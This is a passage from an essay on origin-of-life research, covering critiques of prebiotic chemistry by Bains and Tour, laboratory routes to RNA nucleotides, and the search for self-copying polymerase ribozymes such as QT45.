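The biochemist William Bains thinks that most experiments on these later steps have little to do with the origin of life. *Getting Beyond the Toy Domain* (Bains, 2020) compares them with SHRDLU, an early artificial intelligence program by Terry Winograd. SHRDLU followed instructions in ordinary English about "Blocks World", a simulated box of coloured shapes. Told to put the ball in the large box, it could work out that it had to take the pyramid out first. Its methods depended on having only a few kinds of object and a few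 possible actions. Bains argues that they could not have produced a program that could help in a kitchen, even on a much faster computer, although that had looked like a small step.

Bains sees the same weakness in prebiotic chemistry. Chemists start with pure ingredients and stop the reaction when the yield of the product they want is highest. On the early Earth, each ingredient might have been a trace in a mixture of thousands of others, and the ingredients would have reacted with one another and with the product. Bains says that chemists get tar when they try anything close to a realistic mixture.

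The effect on long chains is severe, because a molecule that can attach to a growing chain may also stop it growing. A chain of 15 amino acids needs 14 successful joins. If one in ten of the molecules that attach stops the chain, about 23% of chains reach that length. If half of them stop it, about one chain in 16,000 does.

Bains made a more realistic estimate for the mixture of small, soluble organic molecules in the Murchison meteorite. Drying out this mixture would give chains of 15 amino acids, in any order, with a yield of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in two billion. For chains with a pattern that might form a pore in a membrane, the yield would be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Bains calls the assumptions behind these figures optimistic.

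These yields are tiny but not zero. A gram of amino acids contains several thousand billion billion molecules, so even the smaller figure would allow up to roughly a million suitable chains per gram. But they would be scattered among all the other chains, with nothing to collect or copy them.

Bains also compares the field to nineteenth-century astronomy. Astronomers then had careful, quantitative theories of why the Sun shines, such as the idea that it gave off heat as it slowly shrank. All of them were wrong, and more work on them would not have helped, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. Bains suspects that explaining the origin of life also requires ideas nobody has had yet, and estimates that the field is at least 50 years too early.

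The goal was reachable in both comparisons. Physicists found out why the Sun shines, and computers now follow ordinary English, using neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text instead of rules like SHRDLU's. If Bains is right, today's programmes could be failing even if chemists will one day explain the origin of life.

But the comparisons can't show that he is right. We know that SHRDLU's methods and the shrinking Sun were dead ends because we know what replaced them. Scientists have successfully extended other toy domains. Newton's first model of the solar system had a single planet going round a fixed Sun, and he and later astronomers added the complications.

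### Tour's call for a pause

The synthetic chemist James Tour had made a similar complaint the year before in *Time Out* (Tour, 2019), writing that the goal of explaining life's origin "remains as distant today as it was in 1952". He says researchers still buy highly purified chemicals, mix them in a carefully chosen order, and publish bold claims about the result. He finds it odd that skilled chemists, with 67 years to try, cannot make life's molecules in the right mirror-image forms under early-Earth conditions if nature once did so unaided.

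Tour is persuasive when he criticises the bold claims. In one of his examples, a Harvard experiment produced tiny plastic-like bubbles that grew until they burst, but the university's newspaper told the public that the researcher had created cell-like structures that replicate and show signs of evolution.

The claim about distance is harder to defend, because nobody knows how many steps remain and so nobody can say how far away the goal is or was. Tour's two main complaints also weaken each other. If researchers spent most of those 67 years on experiments that could never have given the answer, their failure is only a reason to try different experiments, and is weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved.

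Tour instead asks for a "time out", in which leading researchers would agree on standards for judging the work and admit what they cannot explain. Agreed standards would help any funder. A pause in laboratory work would be less useful, because it would stop the experiments that could show whether Bains and Tour are right about realistic mixtures.

### Messy mixtures and real hot springs

The toy-domain criticism applies less to Miller's own experiment than to many later ones. Miller started from simple gases and water, added nothing during the run, and ended with a mixture he could only partly identify. Some chemists now deliberately work this way, using mixtures and accepting impure products, and call it "messy chemistry".

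Sometimes the mixture works better than the pure ingredients. Fatty acids are simple molecules that can form membranes like those around cells, but dissolved calcium and magnesium stop them from doing so in seawater. Bains mentions a finding that amino acids can bind to fatty acids and let them form membranes there. Pianowski describes another case, in which two small organic acids reacted without enzymes to produce more than a dozen compounds related to those in living metabolism. Bains welcomes some of this work but thinks any one such reaction has only a small chance of being part of the real answer.

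Other researchers have worked outside the laboratory. The biochemist David Deamer, whose book *Assembling Life* prompted Bains's essay, thinks that life began in freshwater pools in volcanic areas. As a pool dries, fatty acids settle into stacked layers and trap smaller molecules between them. Drying also removes the water that would keep those molecules from joining into chains. When the pool refills, the layers break up into tiny bubbles, some with chains inside. Over many cycles, the bubbles whose contents happen to make them more stable would tend to last.

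Deamer has shown that such layers form in water from hot springs, and that compounds extracted from the Murchison meteorite can also form them. He has put chemicals into hot pools, some of them extremely acidic, and found that small molecules can join into chains there. Bains regards this as a real advance on drawing diagrams. But Deamer used pure nucleotides to make chains resembling RNA. Tour adds that the experimenters had not confirmed that the right bonds joined the units, and that sugars or amino acids in the mixture would have interrupted the chains.

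The trials therefore used realistic surroundings but not realistic ingredients. A more informative test would repeatedly dry and wet a mixture like the one in the Murchison meteorite, then look for long chains. Bains has already published an estimate of how few there should be, so if chemists found many more, he could not easily explain it away. Deamer has built equipment that can run 24 combinations of conditions at once, and Bains would like to see such experiments on a much larger scale.

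Pianowski is more hopeful than either critic. In a review published in October 2026, Pianowski writes that many gaps remain between laboratory experiments and the early Earth, but that chemists have filled others with "unexpectedly high accuracy".

| Step | What chemists have managed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids | Made them in several gas mixtures, and from carbon monoxide and cyanide on a nickel mineral | The original reason why life uses the left-handed forms |
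| Membranes | Made fatty acids from carbon monoxide and hydrogen over meteoritic iron, and got simple membranes to grow and divide | Agreement on whether the first living systems had membranes or formed in porous rock |
| Metabolism | Got many compounds from modern metabolic cycles to form and react without enzymes | A demonstration that early cells could take over such reactions and control them |
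| Proteins | Linked amino acids into short chains with the help of a volcanic gas | A general way to make or copy a long chain in a particular order |

Tour accepts that the research has become more sophisticated since 1952, and this list supports that. The list doesn't show how much closer the goal is, because most entries are about separate steps. Pianowski concedes to the critics that some of the best reactions, including those that make the units of RNA, work only if the chemist adds the ingredients in the right order and amounts, which would be hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

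The two sides therefore agree on much of the laboratory results. Pianowski thinks principles found in simple chemical systems will very probably hold in much more complicated ones, as Winograd had hoped of SHRDLU, and Bains thinks they mostly won't. Chemists can test this for a particular reaction by adding the missing complications and seeing whether it still works.

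## Chemistry: making the units of RNA

Until 2009, chemists had no convincing way to make nucleotides, the units of RNA, even when they added the ingredients in the right order themselves.

A nucleoside is a base joined to ribose, or a nucleotide without its phosphate group. The bases A and G are purines, which have two joined rings, while C and U are pyrimidines, which have one. Every pair in RNA contains a purine and a pyrimidine, so copying requires both kinds.

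The obvious plan was to make the base and the ribose separately, join them, and then add the phosphate. Robertson and Joyce (2012), in *The Origins of the RNA World*, call this conceptually the simplest approach. Chemists succeeded in making bases. Oró had made adenine so easily from hydrogen cyanide that Miller called the synthesis "the rock of the faith". Chemists also made cytosine, the base C, from urea and cyanoacetylene, a small molecule that forms when electricity passes through nitrogen and methane. They had much more trouble making ribose and joining it to the bases.

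### Ribose and the formose reaction

In 1861 the Russian chemist Alexander Butlerov heated formaldehyde in alkaline water and got a mixture of sugars. Chemists call this the formose reaction. Two formaldehyde molecules, with one carbon atom each, combine very slowly into glycolaldehyde, which has two. Glycolaldehyde reacts with more formaldehyde much faster, forming sugars with three carbons, then four. A four-carbon sugar can split into two molecules of glycolaldehyde, each of which starts the cycle again, so the reaction speeds up until the formaldehyde runs out.

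Some ribose, which has five carbons, forms along with nearly every other sugar of three to six carbons. Shapiro (1988), in *Prebiotic Ribose Synthesis*, estimated from the best published results that ribose made up somewhat less than 1% of the yield. The sugars also start to break down as soon as the formaldehyde runs out. In one run at 60 °C, the group of sugars that includes ribose peaked after 10 to 13 minutes. Unless a chemist stops the reaction in time, it produces tar. The nitrogen compounds that form the bases would also react with the formaldehyde and the sugars, so ribose and the bases could hardly have formed in the same pool.

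Many scientists nevertheless thought this step was no longer a problem. Shapiro collected confident statements from textbooks and articles of the 1970s and 1980s, and found that the source most often cited for ribose was a 1967 letter of less than two pages. The experimenters reported a 3.8% yield, but identified the ribose only by how far it moved in a single test, and other sugars in the mixture might have moved just as far. They also tried a more realistic, dilute solution of formaldehyde, but did not report any ribose from it. Later writers still cited the letter as evidence that dilute solutions produce ribose.

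Larralde, Robertson and Miller (1995) added to the doubts in *Rates of decomposition of ribose and other sugars*, measuring how quickly ribose breaks down in roughly neutral water. At 100 °C, half of it was gone in 73 minutes. Extrapolation gave half-lives of 300 days at 25 °C and 44 years at 0 °C. At 25 °C, about one molecule in 4,600 would be left after ten years. They concluded that the first genetic material had not contained ribose or any other sugar.

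That conclusion depends on the measurements and on the assumption that ribose had to build up as a free sugar before it became part of anything else, though Larralde and colleagues did allow for ribose that reacted as soon as it formed. The half-life also depends on acidity. *Dry/Wet Cycling and the Thermodynamics and Kinetics of Prebiotic Polymer Synthesis* (2016) uses the same data to estimate that the half-life at 80 °C is 1.3 days in neutral water and 3.4 years in mild acid. Borate minerals can also protect ribose, but Pianowski describes the protection as moderate at best and notes that researchers disagree about how common these minerals were.

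### Joining the base to the sugar

A laboratory can buy pure ribose, so Leslie Orgel's group could test the joining step on its own. Fuller, Sanchez and Orgel (1972), in *Studies in prebiotic synthesis. VII*, heated ribose and purine bases with the salts left by evaporated seawater and obtained nucleosides. Orgel (2004), in *Prebiotic Chemistry and the Origin of the RNA World*, gives the best yields as 8% for inosine, a close relative of the units in RNA, and 3% for adenosine, the nucleoside of A. Most of the adenine that reacted attached to the ribose in the wrong place. Nobody had reported a way to join ribose directly to C or U.

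If a 1% yield of ribose is followed by a 3% yield of adenosine, the overall yield is 0.03%. This estimate is generous because the 3% figure comes from pure ribose, while the formose reaction produces a mixture.

Sanchez and Orgel had already tried a different order in 1970. They added cyanamide, a small nitrogen compound, to ribose and then cyanoacetylene, which built the base C piece by piece on the sugar. But the base ended up on the wrong side of the sugar ring. Ultraviolet light moved it to the right side in only about 5% of the molecules and, according to *Exploring the Emergence of RNA Nucleosides and Nucleotides on the Early Earth* (2018), destroyed most of the others. The method also still required ribose.

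### Dream, nightmare and simpler polymers

In 1993 Gerald Joyce and Orgel called the idea of a pool of ready-made nucleotides that assembled into RNA and began to replicate "The Molecular Biologist's Dream". They paired it with "The Prebiotic Chemist's Nightmare", the hopeless mixtures that chemists get when they try to make the nucleotides. Orgel was still pessimistic in 2004, when he found "no convincing, prebiotic total synthesis of any of the nucleotides". He and many colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would find a convincing synthesis of RNA, though he did not call the search hopeless. Shapiro went further and excluded RNA from any model of life's origin, as *The strong RNA world hypothesis* (Neveu, 2013) recounts.

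Many chemists turned to the idea that RNA replaced a simpler genetic polymer, or chain molecule. One candidate, TNA, has the four-carbon sugar threose in place of ribose. Another, PNA, has no sugar or phosphate and links its units with the kind of bond found in proteins. Both can pair with RNA, and PNA can act as a template on which nucleotides join, so chemists can at least imagine how RNA might have taken over.

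But work on alternatives to RNA had stalled too. Orgel pointed out that nobody had a straightforward way to make the units of PNA on the early Earth, and that none of the candidates was much simpler than RNA. Eiby and Hassenkam (2025) report in *Who Decides What Is Prebiotically Plausible?* that this is still the case.

### The 2009 route

Orgel's pessimistic review also describes an experiment that turned out to be a step towards the answer. In 2003 John Sutherland's group added cyanamide and cyanoacetylene to a phosphate of arabinose, a sugar that differs from ribose only in the direction of one oxygen atom, and obtained a nucleotide of C with the base on the correct side. Orgel thought this suggested that C and U nucleotides might be able to form under prebiotic conditions, but he could not see where the arabinose phosphate would have come from.

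Six years later Powner, Gerland and Sutherland (2009), in *Synthesis of activated pyrimidine ribonucleotides in prebiotically plausible conditions*, no longer needed it. Their route starts from smaller molecules:

1. Cyanamide reacts with glycolaldehyde in water containing phosphate. The product is 2-aminooxazole, a small ring that is neither a sugar nor a base.
2. This ring reacts with glyceraldehyde, a three-carbon sugar. One of the products is arabinose amino-oxazoline, which contains the whole five-carbon sugar and the first part of the base.
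3. Cyanoacetylene supplies the rest of the base. The base is now attached to the sugar in two places, in a compound called an anhydronucleoside.
4. Phosphate attaches to the sugar and breaks the second attachment. This reverses the direction of the one oxygen atom and so turns the arabinose into ribose. The product is a C nucleotide, with its phosphate already in a reactive form.
5. Ultraviolet light destroys some of the unwanted by-products and converts part of the C into U.

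The third step explains what went wrong in 1970. The second attachment is through the oxygen atom that points in a different direction in each of the two sugars, and the base has to be on the side where that oxygen points. This is the correct side in arabinose but the wrong one in ribose. Powner and colleagues positioned the base first and then made the ribose.

The sugar's five carbons come from glycolaldehyde and glyceraldehyde, and the base's four from cyanamide and cyanoacetylene. The first step combines part of the future sugar with part of the future base. Free ribose never forms, so its short half-life doesn't matter, and no finished base has to be joined to it.

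Zimmer's *In the Prebiotic Kitchen* reports that the biologist Jack Szostak admired the experiment and adds that scientists should be careful about declaring things impossible.

### What the failures counted against

The chemists who failed to join ribose to a finished base were right that the reaction works poorly, and Pianowski wrote in October 2026 that nobody had yet found efficient conditions for it. But their failures counted against one assumption, that the base and the sugar formed separately and then joined. In Lakatos's terms, that assumption was part of the protective belt. The programme's core was the claim that nucleotides could form without living things, which many chemists had also come to doubt.

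How much chemists should have doubted that nucleotides could form without life depends on how likely they thought other routes were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemist in 1970 thought there was a 50% chance that nucleotides could form without life and, if so, a 50% chance that separate assembly was the route. Ruling out separate assembly would lower the first figure to about 33%, and further failures of the same plan would not lower it further. If the chemist had instead given separate assembly a 90% chance of being the route, the first figure would have fallen to about 9%.

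Chemists had some reason to be less sure, because Sanchez and Orgel (1970) had already tried another order. Their negative result was much more useful than another low yield, since it showed exactly which part of the molecule had come out wrong. Tsanakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, from Sutherland's group, say in *A new and potentially prebiotic α-cytidine derivative* (2017) that Sanchez and Orgel's work prompted their own.

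The 2009 result removed one reason for thinking that life could not have begun with RNA, but it didn't show that life did begin that way. It also covered only two of the four nucleotides and, as Powner later told BioTechniques in *The origins of RNA*, "you need a purine to talk to a pyrimidine".

### Both families in one setting

Thomas Carell's group in Munich made purine nucleosides, again by not finishing the base first. *A high-yielding, strictly regioselective prebiotic purine nucleoside formation pathway* (2016) describes how they joined ribose to an unfinished purine, called a formamidopyrimidine, and then closed its second ring. The unfinished base attached at the correct place, and the yield was about 60%, compared with the 3% that Orgel's group had obtained for adenosine.

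The group then looked for a pyrimidine route that would work under the same conditions. *Unified prebiotically plausible synthesis of pyrimidine and purine RNA building blocks* (Becker, Feldmann and colleagues, 2019) starts with cyanoacetylene and hydroxylurea, which gave a small ring compound in 80 to 90% yield. The group dried this compound with urea and a little zinc to make a precursor of the base, then heated the precursor with ribose and boric acid, and 95% of it attached to the sugar. A sulfur compound and traces of iron rearranged the precursor into C, and some of the C turned into U. With a phosphate mineral and more urea, about 19% of the C nucleosides picked up phosphate.

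Purine and pyrimidine precursors formed nucleosides of both families when mixed with ribose in one vessel. The two pathways helped each other. The purine pathway uses metallic zinc and leaves behind dissolved zinc, which the pyrimidine pathway needs as a catalyst.

Becker and colleagues start from ready-made ribose, however, which leaves the origin of the ribose unexplained. Their method also puts the base on the wrong side of the sugar about as often as the right side. The 2009 route has neither problem, but it makes only the pyrimidines. Chemists therefore have a good answer to each difficulty, but no single route overcomes them all.

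Chemists have continued to work on the ingredients. Pianowski describes a reaction in which formaldehyde, hydrogen cyanide and ultraviolet light give glycolaldehyde and then glyceraldehyde, the two sugars that the 2009 route needs. It works in neutral water and avoids the uncontrolled mixture of sugars that the formose reaction produces. *Complex and Messy Prebiotic Chemistry* (2026) argues that complex conditions on the early Earth might have acted as a filter that let ribose accumulate. Researchers would have to show this filtering in a realistic mixture before it could replace the ready-made ribose.

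### Adding things in the right order

Critics of the 2009 route object most to its timing, because the glyceraldehyde must not arrive too early. *Detection of Potential TNA and RNA Nucleoside Precursors in a Prebiotic Mixture* (2013), by chemists working on the route, reports that glycolaldehyde and glyceraldehyde react equally well with cyanamide when all three are mixed, so half of the product is the wrong compound. The first step therefore has to happen before the glyceraldehyde arrives, or in a different place. The route proposed by Becker and colleagues likewise needs several pools, connecting streams, and water that changes between acid and alkaline.

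Long sequences have a further problem, which White and Rimmer (2024), in *Do-Nothing Prebiotic Chemistry*, call the "arithmetic demon". If each step converts only part of the material into the right product, the losses multiply. They estimate that a product must have a concentration of at least about a millionth of a mole per litre to be useful in another reaction. A sequence that starts at one mole per litre, which is very concentrated, reaches that limit after 20 steps if each has a 50% yield, and after only six if each has a 10% yield. Laboratory chemists can avoid this by purifying and concentrating the product between steps.

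Sutherland's group and others have worked on these objections one at a time. *Prebiotic nucleic acids need space to grow* (2018) describes how 2-aminothiazole separates glycolaldehyde and glyceraldehyde from a complicated mixture of sugars by crystallising with each at a different time. Ritson, Battilocchio and colleagues (2018), in *Mimicking the surface and prebiotic chemistry of early Earth using flow chemistry*, ran the steps that make 2-aminooxazole in a continuous flow. Ritson, Poplawski and colleagues (2022), in *Azoles as Auxiliaries and Intermediates in Prebiotic Nucleoside Synthesis*, found that a by-product of adenine synthesis can capture cyanoacetylene and store it as crystals.

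These are real answers, and a critic who said in 2009 that only a chemist could separate the two sugars would have been wrong. But some depend on an extra compound or condition that the early Earth would have had to supply. For example, the stored cyanoacetylene reacted with the sugar compound in formamide, not in water.

### Who decides what is plausible

Chemists have no agreed way to decide how much of this help is too much. Orgel suggested three rough requirements: the starting materials could have been present in adequate amounts, the reactions work in water or without solvent, and the yield is significant. He admitted that the first and third depend largely on the opinion of whoever proposes the synthesis.

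Eiby and Hassenkam warn against enforcing such rules strictly. The early Earth had hot and frozen places and both acidic and alkaline water, and nobody knows which of these conditions mattered. A reaction that yields almost nothing in a few days might also yield a useful amount over thousands of years. They would rather have chemists report every intervention and let different approaches continue side by side.

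The history of the 2009 route supports them. A strict reviewer in 2003 could have rejected Sutherland's experiment on the correct grounds that nobody knew of a natural source of arabinose phosphate. But the experiment showed that the later steps could work, and the group then found a better way to begin. Their point about time is weaker, because a slow reaction helps only if the product lasts long enough to accumulate, and free ribose may not.

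Eiby and Hassenkam also concede that chemists can apparently make almost any compound if they start with pure, concentrated ingredients and carefully change the conditions. If so, making a nucleotide this way is weak evidence that one would have formed on the early Earth, much as success in a toy domain is weak evidence about the real problem. The evidence would be stronger if the synthesis needed less help from chemists.

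White and Rimmer measure how fast each reaction and its competitors run under different conditions, then calculate what a natural pool would produce without anyone intervening. They plan to check the calculation with further experiments. Chemists have not yet measured enough of these rates to do this for a whole route. Until then, they could list every point at which someone has to purify a product or add an ingredient at the right moment, and critics could check whether the list gets shorter.

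## Chemistry: finding an RNA that can copy itself

Chemists can buy nucleotides, so they could try to make RNA copy itself without knowing where the first nucleotides came from. They have been looking for a ribozyme that can do the copying since the 1990s. Chemistry World's *Great strides have been made in the lab with chemical systems* gives Orgel's 1995 description of the goal, a molecule that directs its own synthesis quickly and accurately enough to multiply exponentially. If early life had such a ribozyme, it has not survived in any known organism.

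### Two rounds of copying

A polymerase is a molecule that builds a new strand along a template. A polymerase ribozyme needs two rounds to copy itself. It first builds its complement, using another copy of itself as the template, and then builds a new ribozyme from the complement. The strands bind each other tightly but must separate after each round, and the ribozyme has to finish before it breaks down.

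An RNA that copies itself also has to do so accurately. In *RNA-Catalyzed RNA Polymerization* (2001), Johnston, Unrau and colleagues estimated how accurately. They imagined a ribozyme of 200 units that makes five strands in its lifetime, at least two of which must work for the population to survive. If 160 of the units matter, an accuracy of 99.5% per unit is just enough, because 0.995¹⁶⁰ is about 0.45, or slightly more than two strands in five. Their own ribozyme was 96.7% accurate when all four nucleotides were equally common, and at that accuracy only about one strand in 200 would work.

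### Descendants of one ligase

Chemists find new ribozymes by making an enormous number of random RNA sequences and testing them all at once. They design the test so that any sequence catalysing the desired reaction attaches itself to a chemical tag. They then pull out the tagged molecules, copy them with protein enzymes, and repeat the test under harder conditions, often adding mutations along the way.

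In 1993 David Bartel and Jack Szostak used this method to find the class I ligase, a ribozyme that joins two pieces of RNA end to end. According to *RNA Synthesis by in Vitro Selected Ribozymes for Recreating an RNA World*, they started from about 10¹⁵ sequences, each with 220 random nucleotides, and the ligase joined the pieces about ten million times faster than they join unaided. A polymerase has to make the same kind of bond repeatedly. Researchers soon developed a version that added six nucleotides one at a time, but only on templates that paired with part of the ribozyme.

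Johnston and colleagues removed that restriction. They kept the core of the ligase, attached 76 random units to its end, and ran 18 rounds of selection, which produced a ribozyme 189 units long. Given a primer, a short strand already paired with the template, it could add up to 14 more units, and it worked on every template they tried. In finished strands of 11 added units, 1,088 of 1,100 units were correct, or 99%. The ribozyme's overall accuracy was 96.7%. Finished strands were more accurate partly because a wrong unit slows the next addition, so strands with errors finish less often.

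They thought self-copying might require only a threefold reduction in errors, but at least a hundredfold gain in efficiency and a way to separate the strands. They expected a demonstration "in the not-so-distant future".

Ten years later, Wochner, Attwater and colleagues reported in *Ribozyme-Catalyzed Transcription of an Active Ribozyme* (2011) that a polymerase ribozyme had made another working ribozyme, a small RNA-cutting one called a hammerhead, from single nucleotides. Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues say in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* (2026) that this polymerase, tC19Z, added 95 nucleotides in the time its 2001 ancestor took to add eight. It differed from that ancestor by only four mutations and a short tail that held on to the template. Kojima adds in *RNAの世界へようこそ* ("Welcome to the RNA World") that it was more accurate.

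In 2013 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge announced a ribozyme, evolved in ice, that could copy more than 200 units of RNA, a stretch longer than the ribozyme itself.

Another group, at the Scripps Research Institute in California, tried to widen the range of templates that ribozymes could copy. *Using RNA to Amplify RNA*, published in The Scientist in 2016, reported that the best earlier ribozymes of this family were inefficient even on the short, simple sequences that suited them. The new one, called 24-3, could make several folded RNAs and amplify short ones. *A reverse transcriptase ribozyme* puts 24-3's starting speed at more than two units a minute. One of its descendants could make the class I ligase, the 121-unit ancestor of the family, and another, 71-89, could keep copying a population of hammerheads as they mutated and evolved.

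### Why longer copies were not enough

The ribozymes had clearly improved, by numbers anyone could check, but none could copy itself. The 2013 ribozyme could make a strand longer than itself only if the template had a suitable sequence, and Higgs notes that the ribozyme's own sequence was not suitable.

Attwater, Raguram and colleagues (2018) describe a systematic reason for this in *Ribozyme-catalysed RNA synthesis using triplet building blocks*. A ribozyme works because its strand folds into a particular shape, in which many of its nucleotides pair with one another. Those nucleotides can't then pair with incoming ones, so a well-folded ribozyme makes a bad template. Attwater and colleagues call this the "structure vs. replication" paradox.

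The size of these polymerases made the problem worse. They are roughly 150 to 300 units long, partly because chemists had turned the ligase into a polymerase by adding a second folded section. Changes that made a polymerase better at copying could therefore also make it harder to copy. A longer polymerase was also harder to explain as a product of chance. Johnston and colleagues could not get their ribozyme to work with fewer than 165 units, and they doubted that chemistry on the early Earth could have made meaningful amounts of RNA even a tenth as long.

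Attwater and colleagues evolved a ribozyme that adds three nucleotides at a time instead of one, because chemistry that makes RNA without enzymes produces many pieces two or three nucleotides long. These triplets bind the template more tightly than single nucleotides do, and several binding side by side can open a folded template. During the selection, an RNA that did nothing by itself became the most common in the pool. It paired with the active ribozymes and made them work much better.

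The final version, a pair of RNAs called t5+1, could make both strands of its own catalytic part, but it made them in segments that then had to assemble into a working ribozyme. In August 2026, Szokoli and colleagues wrote that no ribozyme could yet copy itself from single nucleotides.

### QT45

Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, who work in the same Cambridge laboratory as Attwater, stopped improving the old family and searched random sequences again (*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, 2026). They wanted to know how short a polymerase could be, so they gave each candidate only 20, 30 or 40 random units.

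The researchers made the task as easy as they could. They supplied nucleotides in triplets instead of singly, and ran the reactions in ice at −7 °C. When salty water freezes, the ice crystals push the dissolved molecules into thin channels of liquid, which concentrates them. The cold also helps RNA last. A flexible linker held each candidate RNA close to the piece it had to join. In the first rounds, a candidate had to make only one bond. Later it had to add several triplets, on templates that changed from round to round.

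After 11 rounds, the researchers had three small, unrelated polymerases. They mutated all three and ran seven more rounds. The best one was 51 units long and worked nearly as well when trimmed to 45. They named the shorter version QT45, for "Quite Tiny".

QT45 could copy folded templates, including one for a 33-unit hammerhead ribozyme. With all 64 possible triplets in the mixture, the hammerhead yield was 0.39% after 65 days, and the sequences QT45 made cut RNA at about a fifth of the normal rate.

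For the first half of self-copying, some QT45 molecules had to stay folded to do the copying while others unfolded to serve as templates. Triplets hold the strand open, so Gianni and colleagues looked for a triplet concentration that left enough molecules in each state. They again supplied all 64 triplets, so QT45 could insert a wrong one at any point. After 72 days, the yield of the complementary strand was 0.24%. Accuracy was 94.1% per unit, or between two and three errors in a typical copy, and 10.9% of full-length copies had no errors.

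The second half was harder because the ribozyme is the exact complement of the template it has to copy, so the two bind to each other and neither can function. Adding more ribozyme blocked more of the templates. Gianni and colleagues addressed this with a ready-made piece of six units, which binds the template more firmly than a triplet and helps keep the ribozyme off. With this piece and only the triplets that belonged in the sequence, QT45 made new QT45 with a yield of 0.17% in 72 days. About 43% of the full-length copies had no errors.

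An unfinished strand can reach full length without any copying by swapping ends with a ribozyme in the mixture. To avoid mistaking such strands for copies, the researchers put a short DNA tail on the ribozymes they added, so that strands produced by swapping carried the tail and newly built ones did not.

### What QT45 still cannot do

QT45 has made its complement and has made copies of itself from a complement, but in separate reactions. Nobody has yet had it do both repeatedly in one vessel, using the complement it made to make more QT45. Gianni and colleagues copied both strands of a different, simpler RNA together by repeatedly freezing and thawing the mixture and changing its acidity.

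The yields are also far too low. The second reaction contained ten ribozymes for every template, so a yield of 0.17% means about one new QT45 for every 6,000 already there. In the solution Gianni and colleagues normally used, half of the QT45 breaks down in about 117 days, so about a third would break down in 72 days. The self-copying mixture had much less magnesium, which should slow the breakdown, but the population would still almost certainly shrink.

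Errors would be another problem. Gianni and colleagues used the measured effects of thousands of mutations to estimate that fewer than 0.5% of the molecules in a replicating population would still work at QT45's present accuracy. At 97.4% accuracy, which t5+1 has reached, about 12% would still work. QT45 is slightly more accurate than 71-89, the most highly evolved of the single-nucleotide polymerases, which was 90.9% accurate on a comparable template.

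The most serious obstacle may be that the two strands stick together. When Gianni and colleagues used an older, unrelated ribozyme to do the copying, it made QT45 efficiently from the complement, but adding QT45 to the mixture blocked that ribozyme too. A faster catalyst would therefore not be enough. The six-unit helper works, but it fixes part of the sequence in advance, and evolution requires a sequence that is free to vary.

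Higgs thinks that today's polymerase ribozymes are good enough for their role in the RNA world theory. That seems to overrate QT45. It has shown that an RNA this short can carry out each step, which many researchers had doubted. But Johnston's imagined ribozyme had to make two good strands in its lifetime, and QT45 makes a tiny fraction of one. It has been through only 18 rounds of selection, though, so it may still improve a lot.

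### One family for 25 years

Before 2001, Johnston's colleagues had tried to get a polymerase from random sequences in a single step, but they found only ribozymes that stuck the tagged nucleotides onto themselves in the wrong places. Building on the class I ligase worked, so researchers kept doing it. Every ribozyme that copies RNA from single nucleotides descends from that ligase, and so does t5+1. *Structure Of An RNA polymerase Ribozyme Replication Complex* (Cowing, 2026) describes the latest structure, which still has the ligase's core.

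*Bridging the gap from chemistry to life*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, says that people widely assumed only large, complicated RNAs could copy RNA, because nobody had found a small one. The evidence for this was weaker than it looked, because the dozens of large polymerases from different laboratories had inherited their size from a common ancestor and so were not independent findings. They showed what that one family needed, but were little evidence about other possible sequences.

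Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10¹⁶ would fold and work like QT45. They searched only about 10¹³, so the chance that their pool contained one was roughly one in a thousand. They still found QT45, along with two unrelated polymerases. They may have been very lucky, but it seems more likely that there are many kinds of small polymerase, each of them rare, and that a search of this size will usually turn up a few.

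The 25 years chemists spent on the old family helped the fresh search, which relied on methods from that work, including the ice and the triplets, and might have failed without them as the early attempts did. The triplet method dates from 2018, so the avoidable delay may have been only a few years. The old family has also kept improving. *Witnessing the structural evolution of an RNA enzyme* (2021), the paper in which a descendant of 24-3 made the class I ligase, describes how part of the core refolded into a new shape after researchers had begun to suspect that it was stuck.

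But a second search would have taken little work compared with the 25 years spent on one ancestor. It would also have tested the belief that polymerases must be large, which improving the ligase further could not do. Higgs points out that few groups work on ribozymes at all, which makes it more likely that they will all try the same approach.

### Copying without enzymes

Even a perfect self-copying ribozyme would have needed a second copy nearby, because a single molecule cannot be the copier and the template at the same time. *The virtual circular genome model for primordial RNA replication* describes it as highly unlikely that two would arise by chance in the same primitive cell. If chemistry alone could copy RNA, slowly and without any ribozyme, it could have supplied the second copy.

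Orgel and his colleagues worked on this for many years. They let activated nucleotides, which carry a chemical group that makes them ready to react, line up on a template and join. In one of the best results they copied a 14-unit template, but the template contained only G and C, the easiest bases to copy, and the yield was below 2%.

*The eightfold path to non-enzymatic RNA replication* (Szostak, 2012) lists eight obstacles to repeated RNA copying inside a primitive cell and suggests a way round each. Chemists have since made progress on most of them. For example, *Nonenzymatic copying of RNA templates containing all four letters* (Prywes, Blain and colleagues, 2016) reports that short activated strands speed up copying enough that templates with all four bases can be copied in one vessel.

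| Obstacle in 2012 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10–30% of the new bonds attach to the wrong part of the sugar | Perhaps not a problem, because Szostak argued that some wrong bonds would help the strands to separate |
| Heat may not separate double strands of even 30–50 units | Partly solved, since changes in acidity or salt can also separate strands |
| About 17% of added units are wrong, and the limit is about 2% | Still a problem, though strands with errors grow more slowly and finish less often |
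| Copying takes about as long as RNA takes to break down | Faster with the short strands that Prywes and colleagues used, but still slow |
| Used-up nucleotides get in the way, and reactivating them damages RNA | Partly solved, since chemists can activate pieces of two or three units during copying |
| The magnesium that copying needs breaks down RNA and simple membranes | Partly solved, since copying now works inside small membrane bubbles |
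| Copying starts from a primer, which could not enter a primitive cell | A proposed solution, in which RNA fragments act as primers for one another |
| Separated strands rejoin far faster than new ones form | Unsolved, though a thick solvent reduces the problem |

The obstacles interact, so crossing them off one at a time can be misleading. For example, freezing the mixture speeds up copying, but ice crystals burst the membranes. Szostak also found cases where one change might remove two obstacles. Replacing the base U with a version that contains sulfur could make copying both faster and more accurate.

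The last obstacle also hindered QT45, so chemists have encountered it both with and without a ribozyme. Szostak estimated that rejoining would limit copying without enzymes to about one billionth of a mole of RNA per litre. At that concentration, a bubble a few thousandths of a millimetre across would hold only a few strands, probably too few to benefit a primitive cell.

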